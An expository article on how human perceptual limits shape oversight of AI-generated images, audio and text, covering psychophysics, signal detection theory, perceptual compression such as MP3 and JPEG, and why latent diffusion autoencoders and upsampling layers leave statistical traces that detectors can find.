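# Using features that people cannot perceive to oversee AI outputs

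## What can people not see or hear, and why does that matter for oversight?

Generative AI systems produce images, sound and text that people often cannot tell from photographs, recordings and human writing. Many of these outputs still carry traces, which are measurable regularities that a generator leaves in its output, whether or not people can perceive them, such as a faint grid in the pixels of an image or a small excess of certain words in an essay. A detector is a program that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated, and many detectors use traces. An overseer is any person, organisation or machine that checks AI outputs and acts on the result.

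A human overseer who judges a picture by looking at it is applying a test that developers have already tuned the generator to pass. Developers train image and audio generators partly on perceptual losses, which are training objectives built to track human judgement, and they adjust language models towards the answers that human raters prefer. This tuning mainly targets the differences that people notice. A generator that matched real photographs in every statistic would leave nothing to find, and a poor one leaves errors that anybody can see. But where generated and genuine items still differ after such tuning, there is good reason to expect much of the difference to lie in features that people do not perceive, or perceive but do not use.

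### Three ways to miss a feature

Some signals, called sub-threshold signals, are too weak for people to perceive. The detection threshold is the weakest stimulus or difference that an observer reports at a chosen rate. A surface with a ripple in brightness below this threshold looks uniform, even when the observer looks closely. Instruments can measure sub-threshold signals, and people can sometimes perceive them after software amplifies them.

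People can see other features but don't notice them, because noticing them would take counting. Suppose a common word makes up 5% of the words in human essays and 6% of the words in one language model's essays. In a 500-word essay, the expected counts are 25 and 30, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 5 in either direction, so even an exact count would tell the reader little. In 50,000 words, the expected counts are 2,500 and 3,000, and chance typically moves the count by only about 49. The difference is now about ten times the chance variation, and a program can detect it immediately. (These figures are invented, and words in real text cluster by topic, which makes the chance variation larger.) Features like this one are unnoticed regularities, which people miss because of limits in attention, memory and arithmetic rather than eyesight.

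Other features leave only an untrained impression. A listener may find a synthetic voice slightly flat, or a reader may find an essay oddly smooth, without knowing whether the feeling counts for anything. They have perceived the feature but have not learned to link the impression to its cause, and practice with feedback may teach them to. Training can change even quite basic sensory measurements. One example is "backward masking", in which a loud sound hides a quieter one that came just before it. Painter and Spanias (2000) note in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, a review of how audio compression exploits the limits of hearing, that the amount of backward masking in an experiment depends significantly on how much training the subjects have had. So a feature can move from one of these groups to another as the observer gains experience.

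### How experimenters find a threshold

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Its simplest method is to ask people whether they saw something, but a cautious person and an eager one give different answers to the same faint light. A forced-choice test avoids much of this problem. On each trial, the experimenter shows a dim light at random in the top or bottom half of a display, and the observer must answer "top" or "bottom", even if they think they saw nothing. Guessing gives 50% correct, so if the observer reliably scores above 50%, some information from the light reached their decision, even if they would have denied seeing it.

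When the experimenter repeats the test at many intensities, the proportion of correct answers traces an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. A common form is

p(correct) = g + (1 − g − λ) × F(x)

where x is the strength of the stimulus and F rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The guessing rate g is the score of someone who perceives nothing, and the lapse rate λ allows for blinks and slips on stimuli that are perfectly visible. *Quantification of Expected Information Gain in Visual Acuity and Contrast Sensitivity Tests*, an analysis of eye tests, uses a curve of this family for charts with ten possible letters, so that g is 0.1, and sets λ at 0.04. With its value for the steepness of the curve, a person names about 15% of the letters correctly at half the threshold contrast, about 65% at threshold, and nearly all of them at twice the threshold.

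A threshold is therefore a point the experimenter picks on a steep slope. A stimulus just below it still gives people a little information, but a stimulus at a tenth of the threshold gives them practically none.

### Contrast sensitivity

How visible a pattern is depends strongly on how fine it is. Campbell and Robson (1968) measured this in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, using patterns of light and dark bars on a cathode-ray screen. In the basic version, brightness varied across the bars as a sine wave. A grating's fineness is its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle (a centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away covers about one degree). Its contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest luminance divided by twice the mean. The subject adjusted the contrast until they could barely detect the bars. Contrast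 sensitivity, which is one divided by that threshold contrast, peaked at about 4 cycles per degree and fell for both coarser and finer bars. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting curve as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns, for patterns that occupy a narrow band of frequencies.

Campbell and Robson then asked when people can tell two different patterns apart, a question closer to the overseer's problem. A square-wave grating has bars with hard edges. It is the sum of a sine wave at the same frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker sine waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency. The third harmonic, at three times the frequency, has a third of the fundamental's amplitude. The fundamental's amplitude is 4/π, or about 1.273, times that of a sine-wave grating with the same contrast as the square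 wave. If people near threshold detect only the fundamental, they should therefore be 1.273 times as sensitive to the square-wave grating as to the sine-wave grating. For one subject the measured ratio was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025.

The two patterns also looked the same at threshold for gratings finer than about 0.8 cycles per degree. Observers saw soft bars, although the screen showed hard edges that a light meter could have registered. They could tell the patterns apart only when the contrast was high enough for the third harmonic to reach its own separate threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, that took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the bars, while at 1.4 cycles per degree it happened almost as soon as the bars became visible.

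The experiment's only two subjects were its authors. It used adjustment rather than forced choice, so the results depend partly on what each subject counted as "barely detectable". Still, the two agreed closely, and the measured ratios fit a prediction that left little room for tuning. Optics also accounts for part of the limit. With a pupil 2.5 millimetres wide, diffraction keeps every component above 78 cycles per degree out of the image on the retina. A square-wave grating finer than 26 cycles per degree therefore reaches the retina as a sine wave, and practice cannot restore its edges.

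Thresholds also change with viewing conditions. Campbell and Robson report dim-light results for one subject, Campbell, who became less sensitive overall and whose peak sensitivity shifted towards coarser patterns. An overseer can make fine patterns easier to see by enlarging the picture. A fourfold enlargement turns a pattern of 20 cycles per degree into one of 5, close to the peak of the sensitivity curve. Software can also increase the contrast. A claim that an image feature is invisible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer, the screen and the viewing distance.

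### Critical bands and masking

The absolute threshold of hearing is the quietest pure tone that a listener can detect in silence. The ear is most sensitive near 4 kilohertz, where the threshold is roughly 0 decibels on the usual scale for sound pressure. In music and speech, however, what a listener can hear at any moment depends mostly on what other sounds are present.

The reason lies in the inner ear, where sound sets up travelling waves along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the cochlea. Each frequency produces its strongest response at a different place on the membrane, so the ear behaves like a row of overlapping filters, each tuned to its own range, or critical band. Painter and Spanias describe a critical band as about 100 hertz wide for frequencies up to 500 hertz and about 20% of its centre frequency above that. In one classic demonstration, an experimenter widens the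 range of frequencies that a noise covers while keeping its total level constant. The noise sounds equally loud until its range exceeds one critical band, and then it gets louder as the range widens further.

When two sounds are in the same frequency band, the stronger can hide the weaker. This is an example of masking, in which a signal hides a weaker one near it in frequency, time or space. The effect is large, and it depends on the kinds of sound involved. Noise hides a tone much better than a tone hides noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias report, a narrow band of noise at 80 decibels, centred on 410 hertz, was just strong enough to hide a pure tone of 76 decibels at the same frequency. In another, a pure tone at 80 decibels and 1 kilohertz was just strong enough to hide a narrow band of noise at 56 decibels. The hidden tone had 40% of the power of the noise that masked it,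 while the hidden noise had only 0.4% of the power of the tone.

Masking extends into neighbouring critical bands, but weakens with distance. A loud sound can also hide a quieter one for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, and for a millisecond or two before it starts. A drum stroke can therefore hide small errors in a recording just before and after it.

### Sensitivity, bias and the two kinds of error

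A person who reports a faint signal has taken in some evidence and decided that it was enough. Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed the detection of faint lights this way in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, and signal detection theory, which took shape in those years, provides the mathematics for this analysis. The same analysis applies equally well to a person judging whether a portrait is AI-generated.

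The theory assumes that every item produces some amount of evidence in the observer. For genuine items the evidence scatters around one average, and for generated items around a higher one, so that the two bell curves overlap. The observer answers "generated" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, the criterion. The hit rate is the share of generated items that the observer calls generated. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the observer wrongly calls generated, and people who build detectors usually call it the false positive rate. The measure of how well the observer separates the two classes is d′ ("d-prime"):

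d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. So d′ is the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the two bell curves, and a d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the classes apart.

Suppose one picture editor catches 84% of generated images and wrongly flags 16% of real ones, while another catches only 50% but wrongly flags just 2.3%. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well each editor can tell the two kinds of image apart. It is the z value of the catch rate minus the z value of the false-flag rate, which is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first editor and 0 − (−2) = 2 for the second. On an even mix of real and generated images, the first scores 84% and the second about 74%, even though they see the difference equally well, because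 the second needs more evidence before flagging an image. The theory measures this tendency with c, which is minus one half of the sum of the two z values, or 0 for the first editor and 1 for the second. If the newspaper wants more flags from the second editor, training that editor to see the difference better would not address the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that accept or reject recommendations, also argues against relying on a single accuracy score, because a judge's score can change when it gets better at separating good work from bad or when it becomes more inclined to reject, and these call for opposite remedies.

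Detectors output a score and leave the cut-off to the user, so their developers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the detector scores a random generated item above a random genine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores for genuine and generated items form two bell curves of equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), so the editors' d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. An overseer cannot work out from the AUC alone how many honest people a detector will accuse, because that also depends on the cut-off. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches only about 37% of generated items when the cut-off is set so that no more than 1% of genuine items trigger it.

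Where to put the cut-off depends on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a study of how to test people's work with AI, gives the standard rule for someone who checks AI-assisted text for errors. The checker should act when the evidence is at least β* times as likely under an error as under a sound statement, where

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

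V_CR is the value of leaving a sound statement alone, V_H is the value of catching an error, C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_M is the cost of a miss. If one statement in twenty is wrong and all four quantities are equal, β* is 19, so the checker needs strong evidence before flagging a statement. If catching errors matters ten times as much as leaving sound statements alone, β* drops to 1.9, even though the checker's perception hasn't changed.

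An observer who makes no mistakes in a short test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It applies the usual correction, adding half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. Participants could also answer "not sure", and the d′ calculation leaves those answers out, so it describes only the judgements that people were willing to make.

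### Oversight as signal detection

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a general framework for human oversight, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. They define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task, through monitoring and intervention. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers look for cues, notice them and interpret them until the evidence justifies intervening. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already proposed signal detection theory for studying how people catch inaccurate and unfair outputs. They pointed out that someone must first choose a standard for unfairness, since without one there is no fact about which reports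 of it are hits.

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available to the overseer, who must then detect them and interpret them correctly. The three ways of missing a feature fit this scheme fairly well. A sub-threshold signal is not available to an unaided person. An unnoticed regularity is available, but the person fails to detect it. With an untrained impression, the person fails to interpret the cue correctly. Training staff will help with untrained impressions but will not make sub-threshold signals perceptible.

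The framework also separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which developers examine a system's behaviour in aggregate over days or weeks. Its examples of useful cues include deviations from the expected distribution of outputs. A single output rarely shows such a deviation. In the invented word-count example above, a teacher with one essay has almost no evidence, while a publisher with a hundred essays from the same source could be nearly certain.

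This scheme is conceptual, not an experimental result. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on it to four domains (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) and found that it exposed gaps in planning, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether overseers who use the template catch more errors. Under the theory, such measurements should separate how well overseers can detect errors (d′) from how much evidence they require before reporting one (their criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs of an AI decision aid can lead to equal performance even though one of them changes how much evidence people require, and therefore which errors they make. The same distinction applies to machine overseers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests how well language models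 tell AI-written from human-written German texts, and varies a sentence that gives the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. If the theory describes the models' judgements, changing the stated share should shift their criterion but not d′.

A detector acts as a second observer with its own sensitivity (d′), and the person who reads its score sets another criterion for when to act on it. If the score depends on a signal too weak for that person to perceive, they cannot check the evidence by looking or listening again.

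### How an audio coder uses the limits of hearing

For decades, engineers have used perceptual coding, a form of compression that discards what people are unlikely to see or hear. For each channel, a compact disc stores 44,100 samples a second at 16 bits each, or about 706 kilobits per second. A coder can save space by storing values with fewer bits, but this rounds them more coarsely, and the rounding, called quantisation, adds noise. The coder has to put that noise where the music will mask it. Painter and Spanias describe one of the hearing models in MPEG-1, the standard whose third layer became MP3. A coder with such a model works roughly as follows.

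1. It cuts the sound into frames of about 12 milliseconds and computes the spectrum of each, the amount of energy at each frequency. It converts these values to sound pressure levels by assuming a playback volume, since it cannot know where the listener will set the dial.
2. It finds the maskers. A spectral peak that stands at least 7 decibels above its neighbours counts as a tone. The coder pools the energy left over in each critical band into a single noise masker. It then drops maskers too quiet to hear even in silence, and where two lie within half a critical band of each other it keeps the stronger.
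3. It works out how much sound each masker hides, at its own frequency and at those around it, with separate rules for tones and noises because noise masks so much better. It adds these contributions to the threshold in silence. The result is the masking threshold, a curve across the spectrum under which added noise should be inaudible.
4. It allocates bits. Each extra bit lowers the rounding noise by about 6 decibels. A band whose signal stands 20 decibels above the masking threshold needs three or four bits per value, and a band that lies entirely below the threshold needs none.

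In Painter and Spanias's example, a frame of pop music, some parts of the spectrum needed a signal more than 20 decibels above the noise, and others needed less than 3. Some of the high frequencies needed no bits at all, so the coder can delete them.

Listening tests support the method. *Transform coding of audio signals using perceptual noise criteria* (1988) reports a formal test of an early coder that used a masking threshold to set its noise, in which listeners could not distinguish mono recordings coded at 128 kilobits per second from the originals. James Johnston of Bell Labs combined masking with quantisation theory to estimate that a wide range of CD-quality material needs only about 2.1 bits per sample to sound the same, compared with the 16 stored on the disc. These results apply only to ordinary listening. Someone who turns the volume far above the level the coder assumed, or filters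 out the masking sound, may hear the noise.

### A JPEG example

JPEG compresses photographs in roughly the way MP3 compresses music. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average brightness. Each of the others gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a single broad wave across the block to a fine checkerboard. These steps lose no information, apart from tiny arithmetic errors. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table of 64 and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step size.

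In the example brightness table that accompanies the standard, the step for the broadest horizontal ripple is 11. If that ripple's coefficient is 30, dividing it by 11 gives 2.73, which rounds to 3, and the decoder rebuilds the coefficient as 3 × 11 = 33. The ripple is kept but is a tenth too strong. For the ripple that is finest in both directions, the step is 99. Dividing a coefficient of 30 by 99 gives 0.30, which rounds to 0, so the ripple is lost, leaving no record of it in the file. A step of 99 removes every coefficient below 49.5 in size, whether it came from a lens, a sensor or an image generator.

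The steps differ so much because contrast sensitivity varies with frequency. The standard leaves the table to the user, and Watson, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that the table's design should depend on how visible rounding errors are at each frequency. *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* uses a model of human vision to set each step so that the error lies near the threshold of visibility. In one block from a real photograph, the example table leaves six of the 64 coefficients nonzero, and the encoder stores the block in 31 bits instead of 512. No pixel in the rebuilt block differs from the original by more than 5 on a scale of 256 levels.

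Ordinary compression is designed to remove first what people cannot perceive. Posting a generated picture or sending a cloned voice through a messaging app may therefore strip out the fine detail that a detector depends on, even if nobody intends to conceal anything. If a detector finds no trace of generation in a heavily compressed file, that is only weak evidence that the file is genuine. Compression can also erase small changes to large coefficients. With a quantization step of 11, for example, values of 28, 30 and 32 all become 33.

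Some signals too faint for people to perceive survive lossy image compression. Gentler settings round coefficients in smaller steps, which keeps more of the fine detail. Even with a step of 11, a slight increase moves a few coefficients across a rounding boundary (27 becomes 22, but 28 becomes 33), and a program may detect the shift in the averages over thousands of blocks. File compression for text is normally lossless, so an excess of common words is unchanged after zipping and unzipping.

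## Why do image and audio generators leave traces that people miss?

Many image generators contain a compressor that does much the same job as JPEG. Both reduce a picture to a small code while losing little that a viewer would notice. Engineers chose JPEG's step sizes with human vision in mind, whereas the numbers inside the generator's compressor are set by training. The generator composes each new picture as a code and then decompresses it with the same decompressor every time, so every picture carries whatever small errors training did not remove. Most music generators end in a similar stage, and a short calculation predicts the frequencies of some of the traces it leaves before anyone has analysed a recording.

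### Inside a latent diffusion model

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion and many later image generators. Developers train its two parts one after the other. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal to a smaller code and rebuilds the signal from it. The encoder E turns an image x into an array of numbers called the latent, z = E(x), and the decoder G turns the latent back into an image, x̂ = G(z). In a common configuration, the latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, and four numbers at each position instead of three. A 512 by 512 pixel image therefore has 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many as the 16,384 in its latent.

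The other part is the diffusion model, or denoiser. During its training, software adds random noise ε to the latent of a real image, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

where z_t is the latent at noise level t and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise in the latent space and removes a little of it at a time, while the user's prompt steers each step. It then runs the finished latent through the decoder once.

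Rombach and colleagues used this split to reduce computation. Most of the bits in a digital image record details that people can barely perceive, and a diffusion model that works directly on pixels uses a lot of computation on them. They wanted the autoencoder to remove only imperceptible detail, so that the denoiser could work on the content of the picture.

The decoder then has to put fine detail back. An experiment in *PixSDS* (2026) illustrates how much is missing from the latent. The researchers used the encoder, without a diffusion model, to adjust an image's pixels so that its latent would match that of a target picture. The adjusted images filled up with structured noise, but their latents decoded to clean pictures. Many visibly different images can share almost the same latent, so much of the particular texture the decoder produces comes from its own weights (the numbers set in training)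 rather than from the latent.

### Which errors the autoencoder's loss penalises lightly

Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder against an opponent. This is the discriminator C, a second network that looks at patches of an image and estimates whether they come from an original or a reconstruction. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

min over E and G, max over C, of: L_rec(x, x̂) − L_adv(x̂) + log C(x) + L_reg

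L_rec measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. L_adv is large when the discriminator, C, classifies the reconstruction as an original, so the autoencoder lowers the total by producing reconstructions that C misclassifies, while C is trained to classify them correctly. L_reg keeps the latents within a standard range, and Rombach and colleagues give one version of it a weight of only about a millionth.

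The reconstruction term includes a perceptual loss, which in its usual form is

L_perc = Σ w_l × ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x̂)‖²

Here φ_l(x) is the output of layer l in a fixed network already trained on another task, such as recognising objects, and w_l is the weight given to that layer. The loss compares the network's outputs for the two images, so individual pixels matter only through their effect on those outputs. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues, 2025) describes such features as correlating "to some extent" with human judgements of similarity, which suggests that the loss tracks perception only loosely.

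Developers added the perceptual and adversarial terms because training on pixel error alone produces blurry images. Suppose the noise in a camera's sensor is equally likely to leave a pixel 2 levels too bright or 2 levels too dark, and the latent doesn't record which. If the decoder outputs the middle value, the squared error is always 4. If it picks one of the two values at random, the error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Minimising squared error therefore trains the decoder to output the middle value, which no pixel in the real photograph had, and this removes the grain across the whole image.

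The perceptual loss does little to restore the grain because its features mainly respond to coarser structure and ignore sensor noise (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*). The adversarial loss penalises a patch that is too smooth, but it accepts any believable texture, so a lawn with every blade of grass slightly out of place adds almost nothing to this loss. The discriminator also scores patches, so a regularity too weak to show up in one patch will probably survive, even if it is obvious in an average over a thousand images. The errors that these losses barely penalise are close to the ones that people miss.

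The denoiser also makes errors. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues explain that it is trained without the decoder. The loss gives every number in the latent equal weight, although some affect the finished picture far more than others, and squared error again pulls predictions towards an average. The resulting images often lack fine detail. When the researchers added a loss that compares partly decoded latents, the images became visibly sharper and their FID score, a standard measure of realism, improved by 6% to 20%.

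*Order within Chaos* (2026) combines the two stages in one explanation, in which the autoencoder weakens fine noise and the denoiser then produces too little variation at high frequencies. The paper assumes the denoiser has this effect, so the explanation is plausible but still needs supporting measurements.

### The rate-distortion-perception trade-off

Fidelity to an original and realism are different goals, and Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, proved that a compressor generally has to give up some of one to get more of the other. They define the lowest possible bit rate as

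R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

I(X; X̂) is the information, in bits, that the reconstruction X̂ carries about the original X. Δ is the distortion between an original and its reconstruction, such as squared error, and D is the highest average distortion allowed. The divergence d measures how much the statistical distribution of all reconstructions differs from that of all originals, and P is the largest difference allowed.

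Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with a simple case, in which each pixel of a picture independently has a one in ten chance of being white. A decoder that receives no information makes the fewest mistakes by painting every pixel black, which gets 10% of them wrong. But a large genuine picture would almost never be entirely black, so counting the white pixels would expose the fake. The decoder can get the count right by painting a random tenth of the pixels white, but then it gets 18% of the pixels wrong.

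For squared error, they also proved an upper limit on the increase: R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞). This means a compressor can match the distribution of originals perfectly, without using more bits, if it accepts at most twice the squared error. The noisy pixel above shows this doubling, from 4 to 8. *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021) notes that this bound left the actual increase open. *Survey on Visual Signal Coding and Processing with Generative Models* (2024) quotes a proof that the error exactly doubles at a fixed bit rate.

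The theorem allows for a generator that leaves no traces. If P is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector can do better than guess. Blau and Michaeli show that this is possible at every bit rate. A generator that works from a prompt also has no original to stay close to, so the fidelity half of the trade-off does not constrain its final output. The theorem does suggest that an autoencoder trained partly on fidelity will tend to shift the statistics of whatever passes through it. The traces in today's generators come from this kind of compromise and from the limits of particular networks, and a better generator could have fewer.

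The word "perception" can also mislead here, because the divergence d counts any statistical difference, visible or not. A set of pictures that all contain an invisible grid would score badly on P but look perfect. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) stresses that equating divergence with perceptual quality is a modelling assumption. The theorem therefore does not predict which differences people will miss.

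### Locating the trace in the autoencoder

If the argument so far is right, the autoencoder alone should leave a measurable trace, even on a real photograph. Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with inpainting, in which a user marks part of a photograph and the model fills it in. A latent diffusion model has to encode and decode the whole photograph to do this, so the unmarked background changes slightly too. The researchers measured the distance between the frequency spectra of each background and its original after each stage of processing.

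| Processing | Spectral distance in the background | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 17.9 | 97.3% |
| Add the denoiser, with the latents frozen | 18.2 | 98.9% |
| Full inpainting | 18.4 | 100% |

Passing real images through the autoencoder reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and adding the denoiser contributed another 1.6%.

They also checked which part of an inpainted picture a detector responds to. A 2023 detector that relies on frequency patterns flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only gone through the autoencoder and contained no generated content. It flagged 89% of ordinary inpainted pictures. The rate was 88% when the researchers replaced the generated area with the original pixels and kept the decoded background, but fell to 11% when they kept the generated area and restored the original background. The detector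 was responding almost entirely to traces left by the decoder. Other detectors depended on these traces less, and one based on the meaning of an image flagged 68% of the autoencoded photographs.

Their explanation treats a photograph as a scene plus sensor noise and uses a standard identity for variance:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

An autoencoder that minimises squared error outputs roughly E[x | z], the average of all the images that share the latent z. Its output therefore keeps only the variation that the latent records. Noise that the latent doesn't record disappears, which leaves the picture with too little power at high frequencies. Real autoencoders also use perceptual and adversarial losses, so this description applies only approximately. Measurements are still consistent with it, since the autoencoder's error rose closely with the amount of high-frequency content across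 images (a correlation of 0.94).

The 97.3% figure applies to backgrounds that the model was not asked to change, with the latents frozen, so the denoiser had almost no chance to leave traces. The denoiser may contribute much more to a picture generated from scratch. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports an experiment in which real images were partly noised in latent space and then regenerated. One detector's score rose sharply with the number of steps, well before standard measures of image quality showed appreciable damage. All these images went through a decoder, so the decoder alone can't explain the rise.

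The autoencoder's trace is not completely invisible either. In Nebioglu and colleagues' test, people recognised 63.8% of ordinary inpainted pictures as edited, but only 56.2% after the original backgrounds were restored. Most of that difference came from faces, where the decoder's small distortions are easiest to see.

If the autoencoder leaves most of the trace, a detector should be able to learn it without seeing a generated image. Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin (2024), in *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images*, trained detectors on about a million crops of real pictures and a million such crops passed through one Stable Diffusion autoencoder. They tested the detectors on pictures from 12 generators, some of which use other autoencoders, and reported high accuracy with few false positives. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) applies the same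 idea to sound by running real tracks through the autoencoders of music generators. This produces real and decoded versions of the same pieces, so a detector can't tell them apart by genre, as it might if the real music in a training set were mostly classical and the generated music mostly pop.

### How upsampling produces peaks in sound

An audio decoder has to turn a slowly changing code into tens of thousands of samples per second. Many do this with transposed convolutions, also called deconvolutions. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) showed why these layers leave narrow peaks in the spectrum.

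A transposed convolution with stride k multiplies the number of samples by k. It is equivalent to inserting k − 1 zeros between each pair of neighbouring samples and then sliding a short learned filter, the kernel, along the result. The zeros cause the trouble. Signals inside a neural network rarely average out to zero, because many layers add a constant to their output and some replace every negative value with zero. Call this average μ. With a stride of 4, a constant signal μ, μ, μ… becomes

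μ, 0, 0, 0, μ, 0, 0, 0, …

and this sequence is exactly equal to

(μ/4) × [1 + 2 cos(πn/2) + cos(πn)]

where n is the number of the sample, starting from 0. (The bracket equals 4 when n is 0, equals 0 when n is 1, 2 or 3, and then repeats.) So inserting zeros has turned one constant into a constant and two tones. Suppose the output has 44,100 samples per second. The constant sits at 0 hertz. The term cos(πn/2) repeats every four samples, which makes it a tone at 44.1 ÷ 4 = 11.025 kHz. The term cos(πn) repeats every two samples, which puts it at 22.05 kHz, the highest frequency that this sampling rate can represent.

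The same thing happens with any stride k. Inserting zeros copies the signal's whole spectrum, including the strong component at zero hertz, to every multiple of the old sampling rate f. The new sampling rate, kf, can represent frequencies up to kf/2, so peaks appear at 0, f, 2f and so on up to that limit. There are ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 of them (the brackets mean rounding down), so a stride of 4 gives three peaks and a stride of 8 gives five.

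*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (Liu and Liu, 2026) shows how the kernel then makes each peak larger or smaller. With a stride of 4, successive output samples use four different groups of the kernel's weights, so a constant input is multiplied by the sum of each group in turn. With hypothetical sums of 1.00, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98, the output has a ripple that repeats every four samples. This ripple is a tone at 11.025 kHz with 2% of the strength of the constant, and there is no tone at 22.05 kHz. If all four sums were equal, neither tone would appear. The stride therefore determines where peaks can appear, and the weights determine how strong they are. To remove the peaks, training would have to make the sums exactly equal, and Afchar and colleagues argue that a kernel with only a few weights is unlikely to cancel them all.

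Decoders usually stack several of these layers, and each one copies the peaks it receives. If a layer with stride 2 comes before the layer in the example, the added layer's input has 5,512.5 samples per second, so it leaves peaks at 0 and 5.5125 kHz. The layer with stride 4 then repeats that pattern around 0, 11.025 and 22.05 kHz. This gives peaks at 0, 5.5125, 11.025, 16.5375 and 22.05 kHz, the same five that a single layer with stride 8 would leave. In general, the formula applies to the product of all the strides. Encodec, an audio autoencoder, uses strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, whose product is 320, so it can leave 161 peaks. In its 48 kHz version, they are 150 hertz apart.

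Afchar and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation covers only simple chains of layers and doesn't prove that the peaks survive every other operation in a real network. They checked this by experiment and found peaks inside Encodec at the predicted frequencies after each layer.

Researchers knew about this problem years earlier from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which led image generation before diffusion models. Uneven upsampling gives images a faint checkerboard texture. The effect can be much worse in audio, where *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the audio GAN WaveGAN, describes it as an abrasive tone. The paper also explains why an adversarial loss helps less with audio. A discriminator can learn to reject a checkerboard because it is rare in real photographs, but a tone at the artifact's frequency may well occur in real music.

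### Why listeners miss the peaks

Developers worked to reduce the abrasive tones they could hear. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers of MelGAN, an early speech generator, chose their kernel sizes partly for this purpose. Developers who tune by ear stop once they can no longer hear a tone, which may be long before it is too weak to measure.

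Spectral analysis can detect a steady tone much too faint for people to hear, because the ear is poor at picking out one frequency from the sounds around it. To look for peaks in synthetic speech, Liu and Liu divided the spectrum of ten-second recordings into bins 0.1 hertz wide. By Painter and Spanias's rule, a critical band near 10 kHz is about 2,000 hertz wide, or 20,000 of those bins. Suppose noise fills the band evenly and a steady tone is 30 decibels below the noise's total power. A listener would almost certainly not hear the tone. But the noise is spread across 20,000 bins, so its power in each is about 43 decibels below the total, while all the tone's power falls in one bin, which would stand about 13 decibels above its neighbours.

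Software can also average over minutes of audio, as Afchar and colleagues do. The notes change, so the melody blurs into a smooth curve, while the peaks stay in place. A person doesn't get the same benefit from listening to the track again.

The method still works on recent music generators. Dugelay and colleagues trained a detector on songs from version 5 of Suno, a commercial generator, and the pattern it learned has peaks near 8 and 11.2 kHz. Suno doesn't publish its architecture, so outsiders can't check whether its strides predict those frequencies. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten music generators, lists periodic patterns from upsampling among the recurring signatures.

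### What depends on design, training and architecture

Afchar and colleagues tested their claim about architecture by training the same audio autoencoder, DAC, four times. Two runs used the same music with different random starting weights, and the other two used different music collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, up to the highest frequency that each collection contained. In WaveGAN, the peaks appear even before any training. Its researchers set the network's weights at random a thousand times, and the average response had sharp peaks at multiples of 250 hertz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, the sampling rates inside the network. The positions of these peaks follow from the number of zeros between samples, so neither the data nor the training can move them.

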